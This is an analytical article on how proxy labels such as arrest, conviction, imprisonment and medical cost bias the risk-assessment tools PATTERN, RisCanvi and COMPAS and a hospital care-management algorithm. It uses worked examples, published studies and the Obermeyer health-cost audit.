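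The Bureau of Prisons announced in September 2023 that it was working with the University of California, Berkeley, to build an outcome measure based on reconviction. The National Institute of Justice hoped this might reduce some of the differences in PATTERN's predictions across racial and ethnic groups, but did not know when the data would be ready. PATTERN's general scales overpredicted recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people. The researchers measured this against the tool's own label, so the result is evidence of a poor fit to that label but cannot establish whether the label itself is biased.

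### Rebuilding the RisCanvi label

RisCanvi has the strictest definition of the three tools. Its outcome, which Catalan officials call penal recidivism, occurs only when a person receives a prison sentence and enters prison to serve it. The tool uses 43 facts about a prisoner, such as age at first offence and level of education, to estimate whether this will happen within five years of release. Prison staff consult the result when they advise on parole, sentence conditions and rehabilitation.

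A list of people who came back to prison is not enough to produce this label. Courts can be slow, so some people finish one sentence and then return for a crime they committed before it began. Suppose a man commits a fraud in 2009 and a robbery in 2010. He serves his sentence for the robbery and leaves prison in 2013, and a year later a court sends him back for the fraud. He has returned to prison within five years of his release without committing a new crime.

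Officials had been applying the legal rules to each case by hand. This took so long that RisCanvi often lacked recent training data. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, wrote a program to do it, working with researchers at Catalonia's Department of Justice who specialise in how sentences are carried out. They published a condensed version, which goes through all of a person's court cases as follows:

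1. Skip the case that led to the imprisonment from which the person has just been released.
2. If a case ended in a conviction, ignore any crime dated before the release and note the date of the earliest one after it.
3. If the database lists a case as "preventive sentencing", note the date of detention.
4. Skip all other cases.
5. Label the person a recidivist if the earliest date noted is less than five years after release.

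The program's first version contained mistakes, so Singh and Castillo sent its labels to the Department's researchers, who checked a random sample and explained each error they found. Singh and Castillo used those explanations to revise the rules, then repeated the process until the program's labels fully matched the researchers'. They also checked its output against existing labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015, then applied it to the later years. The finished dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39% of them labelled "recidivist". It is about 17 times as large as RisCanvi's current training data.

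Under the published rules, the five years run to the date of the new crime, so a burglary in the fifth year counts even if the trial comes later. As in Norway, the result therefore depends on how long researchers wait for the courts. The recidivism rate was 44% for people released in 2010–2014 and 29% for people released in 2019, whose five years ended in 2024. Unfinished cases could account for some of that fall, though changes in behaviour or policing could also explain it.

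The rule for "preventive sentencing" seems to cover custody before a verdict, since it uses a detention date. If so, the label includes some people whom no court has convicted of the alleged crime. The condensed rule also doesn't check when that crime took place, so a man who is released and then detained over an older allegation might count as a recidivist, unless the full program has a safeguard that the summary leaves out.

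Singh and Castillo also faced ProPublica's problem with incomplete follow-up. Their training data include everyone released in 2010–2014 but only the recidivists released in 2015–2018, because nobody from those later years could count as a non-recidivist by 2019. This raises the share of recidivists in the training data to about 55%. They included the extra recidivists after finding that models trained without them were less accurate. They tested their models on all releases from 2019, so the imbalance does not distort the test data as it distorted ProPublica's.

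The checks are good evidence that the program applies the official definition correctly. They cannot show that the definition captures reoffending, because the program and the people who checked it followed the same protocol. If the protocol leaves out a type of crime, both will miss it and still agree. For example, the protocol counts someone fined for theft as a non-recidivist.

Singh and Castillo call the existing labels "ground truth" and contrast their approach with using proxy labels such as rearrest. The labels are ground truth about penal recidivism, but if prison staff want to know whether a person will commit another crime, imprisonment is also a proxy.

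### Whether arrest or conviction is closer to reoffending

Some researchers prefer to measure recidivism by arrest rather than conviction, because each later stage of the justice process depends on more decisions by officials. In their 2022 review, the National Academies describe convictions as the product of decisions by prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and juries. A guilty person may avoid conviction because a witness moves away or a prosecutor has too many cases.

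Singh and Castillo argue for using a later stage than arrest, such as conviction, because an arrest needs only suspicion, while a conviction follows scrutiny in court. They add that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model trained on arrests can reinforce that inequality. The surveys of drug use described earlier support their claim that arrest rates are unequal.

The two arguments concern different errors. An arrest label counts innocent people as reoffenders if police arrest them, and a conviction label misses more of the guilty. An example with invented numbers shows how these errors interact with unequal policing. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison in each of two districts, and 400 in each reoffend. Police in District A arrest 50% of those who reoffend and 5% of those who do not. In District B, where police patrol more heavily, the figures are 70% and 10%. Courts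 in both districts convict 60% of the guilty people arrested and 10% of the innocent people arrested.

| | District A | District B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |
| People with an arrest | 230 | 340 | 1.48 |
| Innocent people among them | 30 | 60 | 2.00 |
| People with a conviction | 123 | 174 | 1.41 |
| Innocent people among them | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |

In District A, the courts filter out most of the innocent people who are arrested, as supporters of the conviction label expect. Innocent people make up 13% of those with an arrest but only 2% of those with a conviction. However, the conviction label misses 280 of the 400 people who reoffended there, while the arrest label misses 200.

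Using convictions instead of arrests reduces the inequality only slightly. People in the two districts behave alike, yet District B has 48% more arrests and 41% more convictions. Courts can free innocent people who were arrested, but the guilty people whom the police never found are still missing from the data. This limits the due process argument most for drug offences, where much of the inequality probably comes from whom the police search.

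Discretion causes label bias when it varies with the person. If officials were equally lenient towards everyone, the conviction rate would fall without favouring either district. But if courts in District B convicted 75% of guilty arrestees instead of 60%, District B would have 76% more convictions than District A. If they convicted only 43%, the two districts would have almost the same number. An extra stage can therefore increase the bias from policing or cancel it out, and we can't predict which from the number of stages alone.

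Evidence from real cases is mixed. In the American cohort released in 2012, Black people were about 6% more likely than White people to be arrested within five years, about 6% more likely to be convicted and about 5% more likely to return to prison. These figures do not show how much of the difference came from behaviour, but they give little reason to expect that counting convictions instead of arrests would remove it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer bias in arrests from figures showing that Black people are arrested for violent crime at a much higher rate than White people but convicted at a lower one. However, the arrest figures are from 2015 and the conviction figures from 2006, so they do not follow the same cases through the courts. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also accept that convictions may be biased.

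A label based on imprisonment also depends on the judge's choice of sentence. Suppose two people commit the same theft, and the judge sends one to prison because he has a longer record and fines the other. Under RisCanvi's definition, only the first is a recidivist. A long record then predicts imprisonment partly because judges respond to records, so a model trained on this label can exaggerate how strongly a record predicts new crime. The feedback that Singh and Castillo fear from arrest labels could occur here too, since each prison sentence lengthens the record a later judge sees.

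Whether arrest, conviction or imprisonment comes closest to measuring reoffending depends on the crime and the place. Arrest is a better measure than conviction when police rarely arrest innocent people and the courts drop many sound cases, while conviction is better when many arrests are unfounded and courts treat similar cases alike. Imprisonment is the hardest to defend as a general measure of reoffending because it excludes crimes that judges punish in other ways, but it may suit someone who cares only about crimes serious enough for prison.

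### Whether designers had one concept in mind

Agencies use risk scores for several decisions, and not all of them call for a prediction of reoffending. Northpointe told agencies in 2012 that they could use COMPAS scales for decisions about pretrial release, supervision and treatment.

Decisions about release before trial use the narrowest concept of risk. Bao and colleagues cite US Supreme Court cases under which violent crime and flight are among the only concerns that can justify holding a defendant. A judge therefore needs to know how likely the defendant is to commit a violent crime or flee before the trial ends. The COMPAS general scale forecasts any arrest over two years, including an arrest for a petty offence after the case is over. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai explain that developers have a statistical reason to choose a broad event, because arrests for violence are rarer and so give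 a model fewer examples to learn from.

Many pretrial tools predict failure to appear, which covers every missed hearing, but Bao and colleagues note that people often describe this forecast as "flight risk". Some defendants miss hearings because they are hiding from the court, while others cannot leave work or have no transport. The reason for missing a hearing affects which remedy will work, since a text message or free childcare may help a parent get to court but will not stop someone who intends to disappear.

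A judge may care about more than future crime at sentencing, and even a perfect forecast of reoffending would then cover only part of what the judge wants to weigh. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss a study of Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges considered factors such as a defendant's age. Strictly following the risk tool would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other people's. Young people tend to receive higher risk scores, but a judge may also think them less to blame.

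Treatment requires a forecast of a different kind. Staff who have one place on a drug programme need to know how much it would help each candidate. In the earlier notation, with Y* for reoffending, they want the difference

E[Y* | X, no treatment] − E[Y* | X, treatment].

Suppose one man has a 60% chance of reoffending whether or not he attends a rehabilitation programme, while another has a 40% chance without it and a 20% chance with it. A risk score ranks the first man higher, but only the second would benefit from the programme. For this reason, Singh and Castillo argue against basing rehabilitation decisions on RisCanvi. They argue that these decisions need models built to find the interventions most likely to reduce recidivism.

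The designers nevertheless built one idea about rehabilitation into their own models by requiring that a prisoner's score fall, or at least not rise, when the prisoner makes progress on factors such as education. Prison staff expect this, and a tool that raised scores after progress would be hard to defend. But the requirement means the designers wanted something from the score besides the most accurate forecast.

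Reoffending can also be less definite than a yes-or-no label suggests. Criminologists use the word desistance for the process by which a repeat offender stops offending. It is often gradual, with crimes becoming less frequent or less serious, and it may include relapses. Suppose a man who broke into a house every week before going to prison steals once from a shop in the three years after his release. If police arrest him for it, he gets the same label as a man who went straight back to weekly burglary, and a programme that helped him change would appear to have failed.

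More detailed records can capture some of this. Northpointe and ProPublica both used survival models, which account for how long people go before a new arrest. Such a model can distinguish an arrest in the first month from one in the twentieth, but if it covers only the first arrest, it leaves out what the person does afterwards. A developer interested in desistance would need the number, timing and seriousness of later offences. The developer would also have to decide how long a person must go without crime to count as having desisted.

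An agency may also want to predict the recorded event itself, as a prison service does when it plans how many beds it needs. The Catalan researchers excluded old crimes, which would be a mistake for this purpose because a man who returns to prison for a fraud from 2009 still needs a bed. PATTERN's general outcome is closer to what a planner needs because it includes any return to federal custody, although it also includes arrests that don't lead to imprisonment.

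Cofone and Khern-am-nuai hold that choosing an outcome is a value judgement, but that once someone has chosen, the gap between the outcome and what the system aims to predict is a matter of fact. This is right if the aim is clear. They take the aim of COMPAS to be predicting violent crime, and its general scale has a serious fault for that purpose. The same scale would not have that fault for an agency that wanted to forecast its contact with former clients.

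One practical test of whether a label is only misnamed or has replaced the concept is whether the decision would still be justified if everyone described the score accurately. If a probation office uses a "recidivism" score to estimate how many of its clients police will arrest, the label is suitable and only its name is misleading. Calling the score an arrest forecast solves the problem, and Lansing already describes the New York scale that way. If a judge detains a defendant because a high score seems to mean that he will commit a violent crime, the label has replaced the concept. Renaming the score would correct the judge's belief but also remove the reason for the detention, so the judge would need other evidence to justify it.

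Whether PATTERN's label fits depends on the purpose of the extra credits. If the aim is to withhold them from people likely to commit crimes, counting technical violations substitutes a different outcome for the intended one. If the aim is to withhold them from people likely to return to custody for any reason, the label fits, and "recidivism" is a vague word for what it measures.

RisCanvi's official term, penal recidivism, is precise, but that does not control how people use the score. Singh and Castillo cite a provision of Spanish prison law that requires a report, near the end of a sentence, with a "probability judgment" about the person's future behaviour. A RisCanvi score predicts only one part of that behaviour, whether a new crime will put the person in prison. Singh and Castillo also cite press reports that prosecutors opposed parole by quoting high scores that prison staff had already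 reviewed and lowered, giving reasons.

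## What a model learns from a biased label

A model trained on arrests produces a score that combines how likely a person is to offend with how likely police are to arrest that person afterwards. The share of offenders police catch differs between cities, types of crime and groups of people, so a model can forecast arrests well and still rank people wrongly by their risk of offending. If that share were the same everywhere, the scores would be too low but would still rank people correctly.

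### From missed offences to wrong scores

Suppose for now that police never arrest an innocent person. Among people with features X who reoffend, let g(X) be the share who escape arrest. A rearrest requires both a new offence and an arrest for it, so the two probabilities multiply:

E[Y|X] = (1 − g(X)) · E[Y*|X]

Training estimates the left-hand side. If g is 60% for everybody, each score is 40% of the person's true risk. The scores still rank people correctly by risk, and an agency that knew g could correct them by multiplying each one by 2.5. If g varies with X, no single multiplier can correct the scores, and some people rank above others who are more likely to reoffend.

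Data from Tennessee give realistic values for g. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* reports that 54% of the simple assaults that police recorded in the Nashville area led to an arrest, compared with 26% in Memphis. If one person in each city has a 40% chance of committing one simple assault after release, a model that fits arrests perfectly gives the person in Nashville a risk of 0.54 × 40%, or about 22%, and the person in Memphis 0.26 × 40%, or about 10%. Someone in Memphis would need an 83% chance of committing an assault to get the same score as the person in Nashville.

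The example uses arrest rates for offences known to the police, but victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019, so the true detection rates are lower. The example also assumes that each person commits only one offence. If both people committed five assaults, and the chances of arrest for each were independent, the chance of at least one arrest would be 98% in Nashville and 78% in Memphis. The label is therefore most distorted for people who offend rarely.

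False arrests would add a second term, f(X) · (1 − E[Y*|X]), where f(X) is the share of non-reoffenders who are arrested. When f and g both equal a constant r, the result is the earlier formula for random label noise.

The example also assumes that the model knows which city each person lives in. If it doesn't, and the two cities supply equal numbers of otherwise identical people, everyone gets a score of 16%. That ranks them correctly, but underestimates the chance of arrest in Nashville and overestimates it in Memphis. The model will then attribute part of the difference in arrest rates to any other feature that is more common in one city, such as a type of prior charge. A separate tool for each city would avoid this problem, but most jurisdictions lack the data to build one.

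### Which way arrest records are biased

The formula does not show whose offences police miss most often. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examined this for violent crime, using records that police agencies send to the FBI about each incident they know of, covering 16 states from 2007 to 2016. The researchers kept about 3.5 million incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated the share that led to an arrest.

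| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| All five offences | 56% | 42% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the gap in arrest rates depends on where the offences happened. For simple assault in Tennessee, the gap was 20 percentage points, even though the Memphis and Nashville police each arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Memphis had a low arrest rate and accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with a Black offender but only 5% of those with a White offender. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. Detroit police made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state.

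When the researchers compared offenders within each state, the average gap fell to 6 points for both kinds of assault and 11 points for robbery. Location explains more of the difference for assault than for robbery. In most states, agencies with a larger share of Black offenders had lower arrest rates. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some agencies may also fail to report incidents that end without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates.

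The researchers then used a regression to control for the circumstances of each crime, including the weapon, the time of day and whether the victim knew the offender. The estimated association between race and arrest changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they included. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was White, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. A developer therefore could not correct the label by multiplying it by one number for each race.

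For drug offences, the disparity is in the opposite direction, as the surveys described earlier suggest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite similar national figures: Black people account for 12.5% of illegal drug users and 29% of drug arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a Seattle study that used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because police concentrated on particular areas, they arrested Black dealers at a higher rate than White dealers.

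A likely reason for the contrast is how police learn of each crime. They usually hear about a robbery from the victim and then have to find the robber, so a weak investigation means fewer arrests. Drug sales rarely have a victim who calls the police, so officers find them by searching, and arrests rise wherever they search most.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) states without qualification that policing biases crime data against Black Americans. The drug figures support this, but the arrest rates for recorded robberies and assaults do not. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite a meta-analysis finding that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than White ones. This is compatible with the robbery and assault figures, because the meta-analysis concerns officers' decisions about suspects, while those figures include offenders police never found.

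Unreported crimes make the direction of the bias harder to establish. Crimes are generally reported more often when the victim is Black, and most violent crime is between people of the same race, so violent crimes by Black offenders may be reported more often. That could offset fewer arrests per reported crime, which would help explain why the racial makeup of people arrested for violent crime roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in a national survey.

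A label such as "any arrest", which COMPAS uses, mixes these opposing biases. Two hypothetical groups of equal size each contain 100 robbers and 300 drug dealers. Police arrest 36% of the robbers in Group A and 19% in Group B, as in the table above. They also arrest 5% of the dealers in Group A and 15% in Group B (these figures are invented). Group A then has 51 people with an arrest and Group B has 64. If each group had only 100 dealers, the totals would be 41 and 34. The two groups behave identically in both cases, but the mix of crimes determines which one appears more criminal. The direction of label bias therefore depends on the particular label and place, and arrest data as a whole have no single direction of bias.

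### When extra information makes predictions worse

Arrests also enter the model as features, since most risk tools count a person's past arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, in work first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, proved a theorem about what happens when a developer adds another feature, Z, to a model trained on a proxy label. Write s(X) for the score without Z and s(X,Z) for the score with it. Adding Z changes the mean squared error, measured against the concept Y*, by

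V − 2C

where V = E[Var(s(X,Z) | X)] and C = E[Cov(s(X,Z), Y* | X)]. V measures how far the new feature spreads out the scores of people who previously had the same score because they shared the same X. C measures how closely that spread follows the concept. If the label and the concept were identical, C would equal V and the error would fall by V. If C is zero or negative, any change in the scores makes the error larger.

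This leads to a simpler rule when the score depends linearly on Z. A developer should leave the feature out if, among people with the same X, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the concept, or the reverse. The rule identifies only the clearest cases. A feature can also do harm when both correlations are positive, because it helps only if C exceeds half of V.

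The simulated neighbourhood from the first section illustrates the rule. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues scale behaviour, arrests and the intensity of policing to a variance of 1 each. They set the effect of behaviour on arrests, the direct effect of neighbourhood on arrests, and the link between past and future behaviour to 0.4 each. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations in their preprint give the following errors.

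| Prediction based on | Squared error for future arrests | Squared error for future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

For behaviour, the model that includes neighbourhood does worse than giving everyone the same score.

This happens because past arrests are a collider, a variable with two separate causes, in this case past behaviour and policing. The two causes are unrelated across the whole population but negatively related among people with the same number of arrests. That is why, of the two people with the same record compared earlier, the one from the heavily policed district had probably offended less. Among people with the same number of past arrests, heavier policing is therefore associated with less future offending but more future arrests.

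Adding neighbourhood to the model can make forecasts of behaviour worse even when neighbourhood does affect behaviour. With the other settings unchanged, it makes them worse until that effect reaches about 0.38, which is almost as large as neighbourhood's direct effect on arrests.

To try a more realistic case, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another on the same features plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody had a record of actual reoffending, so they simulated it with the formula

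Pr(reoffence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

Here logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of reoffending if Z is 0. If Z is 1, the chance is 31% when ρ is −0.5 and 55% when ρ is +0.5.

The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The smaller model did better when ρ was negative, and the larger one did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The county's data cannot show which case is real, because ρ describes offending that the data do not record. A developer has to choose a value for ρ based on other knowledge of crime and policing in the county, and whether to include location in the model depends on that value.

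Health records allow a test with less guesswork. A commercial tool selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, a proxy for how much care they needed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data from an earlier audit of this tool. The data had been altered to protect patients' privacy and included their later illnesses. The researchers trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

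The smaller model found more of these patients regardless of how many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs well partly because both reflect access to care, so a model that uses past costs favours people with better access. The number of diagnosed diseases is also an imperfect measure of need, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. But it is closer to need than spending is, and the researchers did not have to simulate it.

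The usual advice to include every available feature is sound when the label's errors are random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label equals the concept plus noise independent of all the features, adding features never makes predictions of the concept worse on average. The V − 2C formula gives the same result for yes-or-no labels when police miss a constant share of offences. Extra features can make predictions worse when the errors depend on the features, as they do when g varies with X.

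### Why more data of the same kind do not help

Because a larger sample only brings a model closer to E[Y|X], it cannot correct a biased label.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses this problem assuming the learner has unlimited data. One of its examples is a hiring model trained on the judgments of biased managers. Suppose the best possible rule selects a set of candidates from a disadvantaged group, and two thirds of that set would do the job well. The managers wrongly mark a third of these good candidates as bad. Only 44% of the set (two thirds of two thirds) are then labelled "good", so the rule that makes the fewest errors on the labels rejects the whole set. A model trained on a small sample might accept some of them by luck, but one trained on a large sample will reliably reject them all.

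Extra data can also make a worsening model appear to improve. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) tested five methods of choosing which examples to label next, three of which aim to reduce differences between groups. In one experiment, models predicted whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000, which the researchers treated as a proxy for deserving a high income. To simulate who deserved a high income, they changed some women's labels from "no" to "yes" until the same proportion of women and men were labeled "yes".

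The training set started with ten labelled people and grew one person at a time, up to 200. The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged against recorded income, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. It was less accurate for women when judged against the simulated concept, and that gap widened. A method that collects extra data on whichever group has the lower measured accuracy would have concentrated on men.

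Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to detect offensive language in 1,471 tweets. Some of the tweets were in African American English, which annotators often mistake for offensive speech. About ten people had labelled each tweet, and the researchers kept the label from the annotator most biased against this dialect. They compared the results with labels from annotators told to consider context. As they trained the model on more of the biased labels, its accuracy on tweets in African American English and on other tweets appeared to converge, but the gap measured against the better labels grew.

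Both experiments exaggerate the problem, one by simulating the concept and the other by choosing the worst annotator for each tweet. They still show that it can happen, and that a developer who tests only on the observed labels would see progress. In 2025, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* still described the proposed corrections for biased labels as relying on simplifying assumptions. Even a small sample with a better measure of the concept can help, and in both experiments it would have revealed the widening gap.

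### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Developers can require a model to treat groups alike in some respect, for example by rating the same share of each group as low-risk. Critics argue that such fairness constraints make the model less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics measure accuracy against rearrest. If rearrest is a biased label for crime, a model can become worse at predicting rearrest without becoming worse at predicting crime.

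The Tennessee figures can show that this is possible. Suppose a prevention programme has 100 places for 100 people in Nashville and 100 in Memphis. In each city, half have a 50% chance of committing one simple assault and half have a 30% chance. A model trained on arrests gives the two Nashville groups scores of 27% and 16%, and the two Memphis groups 13% and 8%, so all the places go to Nashville. A fairness rule could instead reserve half the places for each city.

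| Among the 100 people chosen | Highest scores | Half from each city |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 22 | 20 |
| Reoffend, if police miss more offences in Memphis | 40 | 50 |
| Reoffend, if police arrest 54% of offenders in both cities | 40 | 37 |

The rule finds slightly fewer people who will be rearrested but ten more who will reoffend. The last row shows the risk. If police were equally effective in both cities and people in Memphis had only a 24% or 14% chance of offending, the scores would be the same, but the rule would miss three reoffenders. Arrest records would look identical in both situations because they depend only on the product of the offending and detection rates. Without outside evidence about detection, an analyst can at best calculate a range of possible errors.

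Blum and Stangl proved that a constraint can fully undo label bias under certain conditions. Their main result concerns "equal opportunity", which requires the model to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. In the hiring example, managers overlook qualified candidates from the disadvantaged group at random, so the ones they mark as qualified are a random sample of all the qualified candidates in that group. The best rule accepts the same share of them as of the candidates marked qualified in the other group, so it satisfies the constraint even on the biased labels. Under the constraint, a rule that rejected the whole disadvantaged group would have to reject everyone else too, which would cause too many errors.

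The proof assumes that the two groups have the same true rate of qualified people, that the best rule is equally accurate for both, that the labels are not too noisy and that the other group is large enough. Requiring equal selection rates, or equal rates of both kinds of error, works under narrower conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data, provided that the best rule is itself fair and robust and that the bias satisfies certain conditions. Surveys make equal true rates plausible for drug use, but the assumption needs separate evidence for other crimes.

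Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could correct too much, but argue that it does not reduce public safety if it corrects by about the amount of the bias or less. For squared error, this condition is stricter than necessary. If a label makes a group's scores too high by an average of b, lowering them all by d changes the mean squared error by d² − 2db. The correction therefore reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the bias. A correction in the wrong direction always increases the error.

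Their argument is weakest on the direction of the correction. They say that judges want to know the risk of violent crime, and they expect a constraint to improve accuracy by lowering the scores of Black defendants. Evidence about drug arrests supports lowering those scores, but the incident data on robbery and assault do not. Correcting the simple-assault label in Tennessee would raise scores in Memphis, where 89% of recorded offenders were Black. A label that counts any arrest includes both drug and violent offences, so the right correction depends on the proportion of each.

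Their experiment cannot resolve this, because it uses ProPublica's file, which records new arrests. When they required equal shares of Black people and others to receive a low-risk label, the most constrained model gave that label to 1,221 of the 1,244 people in the test, or 98%, which would make nearly any two groups look equal. (The article is inconsistent about which outcome it calls "positive", but its totals match the file's rearrest rate only on this reading.) The model identified 20 of the 441 people who had a new arrest, compared with 210 for the unconstrained model. Accuracy fell from 74% to 66%, barely above the 65% from labelling everyone low risk.

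In a second experiment, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai required a model to have similar error rates for Black people and others. Its accuracy in predicting rearrest fell from 76.5% to 75.9%. Among people with no new arrest, the share labelled high risk fell from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others. But the model also identified fewer of the people who were rearrested, 180 instead of 290. Overall accuracy barely changed because the drop in false positives nearly offset the rise in missed rearrests. Whether this improved predictions of crime depends on how many offences police missed in each group, which the dataset does not record.

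## Audits that use a second measure of the concept

Developers usually validate a model on records they kept out of its training. If those records use the same label, a model that has learned the label's errors will still pass. Finding the errors requires a second measure of the concept, such as patients' illnesses when the label is the cost of their care.

### What ordinary validation can find

Held-out accuracy is the share of new cases in which the prediction matches the label. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people who score 30% have the label. Comparisons of error rates between groups also use the label to count false positives and false negatives. Some fairness tests compare only the share of each group that a model selects. These tests use no outcome, so they cannot show whether the label is sound.

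These tests use only features, scores, group membership and labels. If two cities have identical arrest records, a model will get identical results in both, even if twice as many people reoffended in one of them.

Developers sometimes also remove cases as mislabelled when the model's confident prediction contradicts the label. This can catch a clerk's random slips, but it can make the labels less accurate overall when the errors are systematic. In the earlier Memphis example, people with a 40% chance of committing an assault got a score of about 10%. Among 100 such people, about 40 will commit an assault, and about 10 of those will have an arrest on record. Because the scores are low, the 10 correct arrest labels look wrong, while the 30 people whose assaults were missed look correctly labelled as having committed none.

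Ordinary validation does find other faults. Singh and Castillo found that the current RisCanvi model missed 84% of the people released in 2019 who met the official definition of a recidivist. Their own simple scoring models missed about 17% but wrongly flagged 43% of the others, compared with 5% for RisCanvi. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used sepsis prediction tool that, when outside researchers tested it, missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Both tests compared predictions with an outcome that the researchers already trusted.

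Singh and Castillo also asked whether a prisoner's result depends on which of many similar models a prison service chooses. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy, all trained on the same label. Two randomly chosen models agreed on an average of 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models gave quite different weights to individual features, and most of their disagreements were about people close to the threshold between "recidivist" and "non-recidivist".

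By Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that were each wrong about 30% of people could agree as little as 57% of the time. Their models agreed more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

However, "wrong" here means different from the label. If all 78 models predict that a man will return to prison and he does not, he may have given up crime, paid a fine for a theft, or committed a burglary that nobody solved. The models' agreement doesn't show which of these happened, because every model was trained on the same record of prison sentences.

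Singh and Castillo propose handling disagreement among the models by giving each prisoner the lowest score that any model in the pool produces. This helps people the models disagree about, but it has the same limit, because all 78 models may give a high score to someone whom the label misrepresents.

### Comparing people with equal scores

An auditor can test the label by comparing a model's scores with a measure of the concept that did not come from the label. Write R for the score and M for the second measure. For two groups, A and B, the auditor compares

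E[M | R, A] and E[M | R, B]

at each level of R. If the score represents the concept equally well for both groups, and M does too, the two averages should match.

A gap could also mean that the model fits its label poorly for one group. To check, the auditor repeats the comparison with the training label in place of M. If people with equal scores have similar labels across groups but different values of M, the gap comes from a difference between the label and M, not from poor fit. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals or a record of Y*, but does need evidence that M is a better guide to Y* than the label is.

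### The health-cost audit

The best-known audit concerns the commercial health tool discussed earlier, which predicted patients' medical costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied how a large academic hospital used the tool to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme. Such programmes give people with complex needs extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

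Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool used each patient's claims from one year to predict total costs in the next, and did not use race. The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same scores.

| Patients compared | Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
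|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Cost in the predicted year | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5% of scores | Cost in the predicted year | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic illnesses | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool treated the two groups almost alike as measured by cost, but Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

The researchers traced this to the label. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other barriers, including transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Comparing average costs would have hidden the problem, because Black patients were sicker and their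 care cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

The illness count depends on access to doctors, which probably makes the evidence stronger here. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them, and the true gap may be larger than the recorded one. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and less well-controlled diabetes.

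To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No tool could achieve this in advance, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the tool was meant to predict.

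In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models using the same method and the same patients but three different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic illnesses. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table gives the share of each outcome that belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

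| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but the models differed by less than five percentage points on every outcome. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubled. A developer who looked only at predictive performance might have thought the choice of label unimportant.

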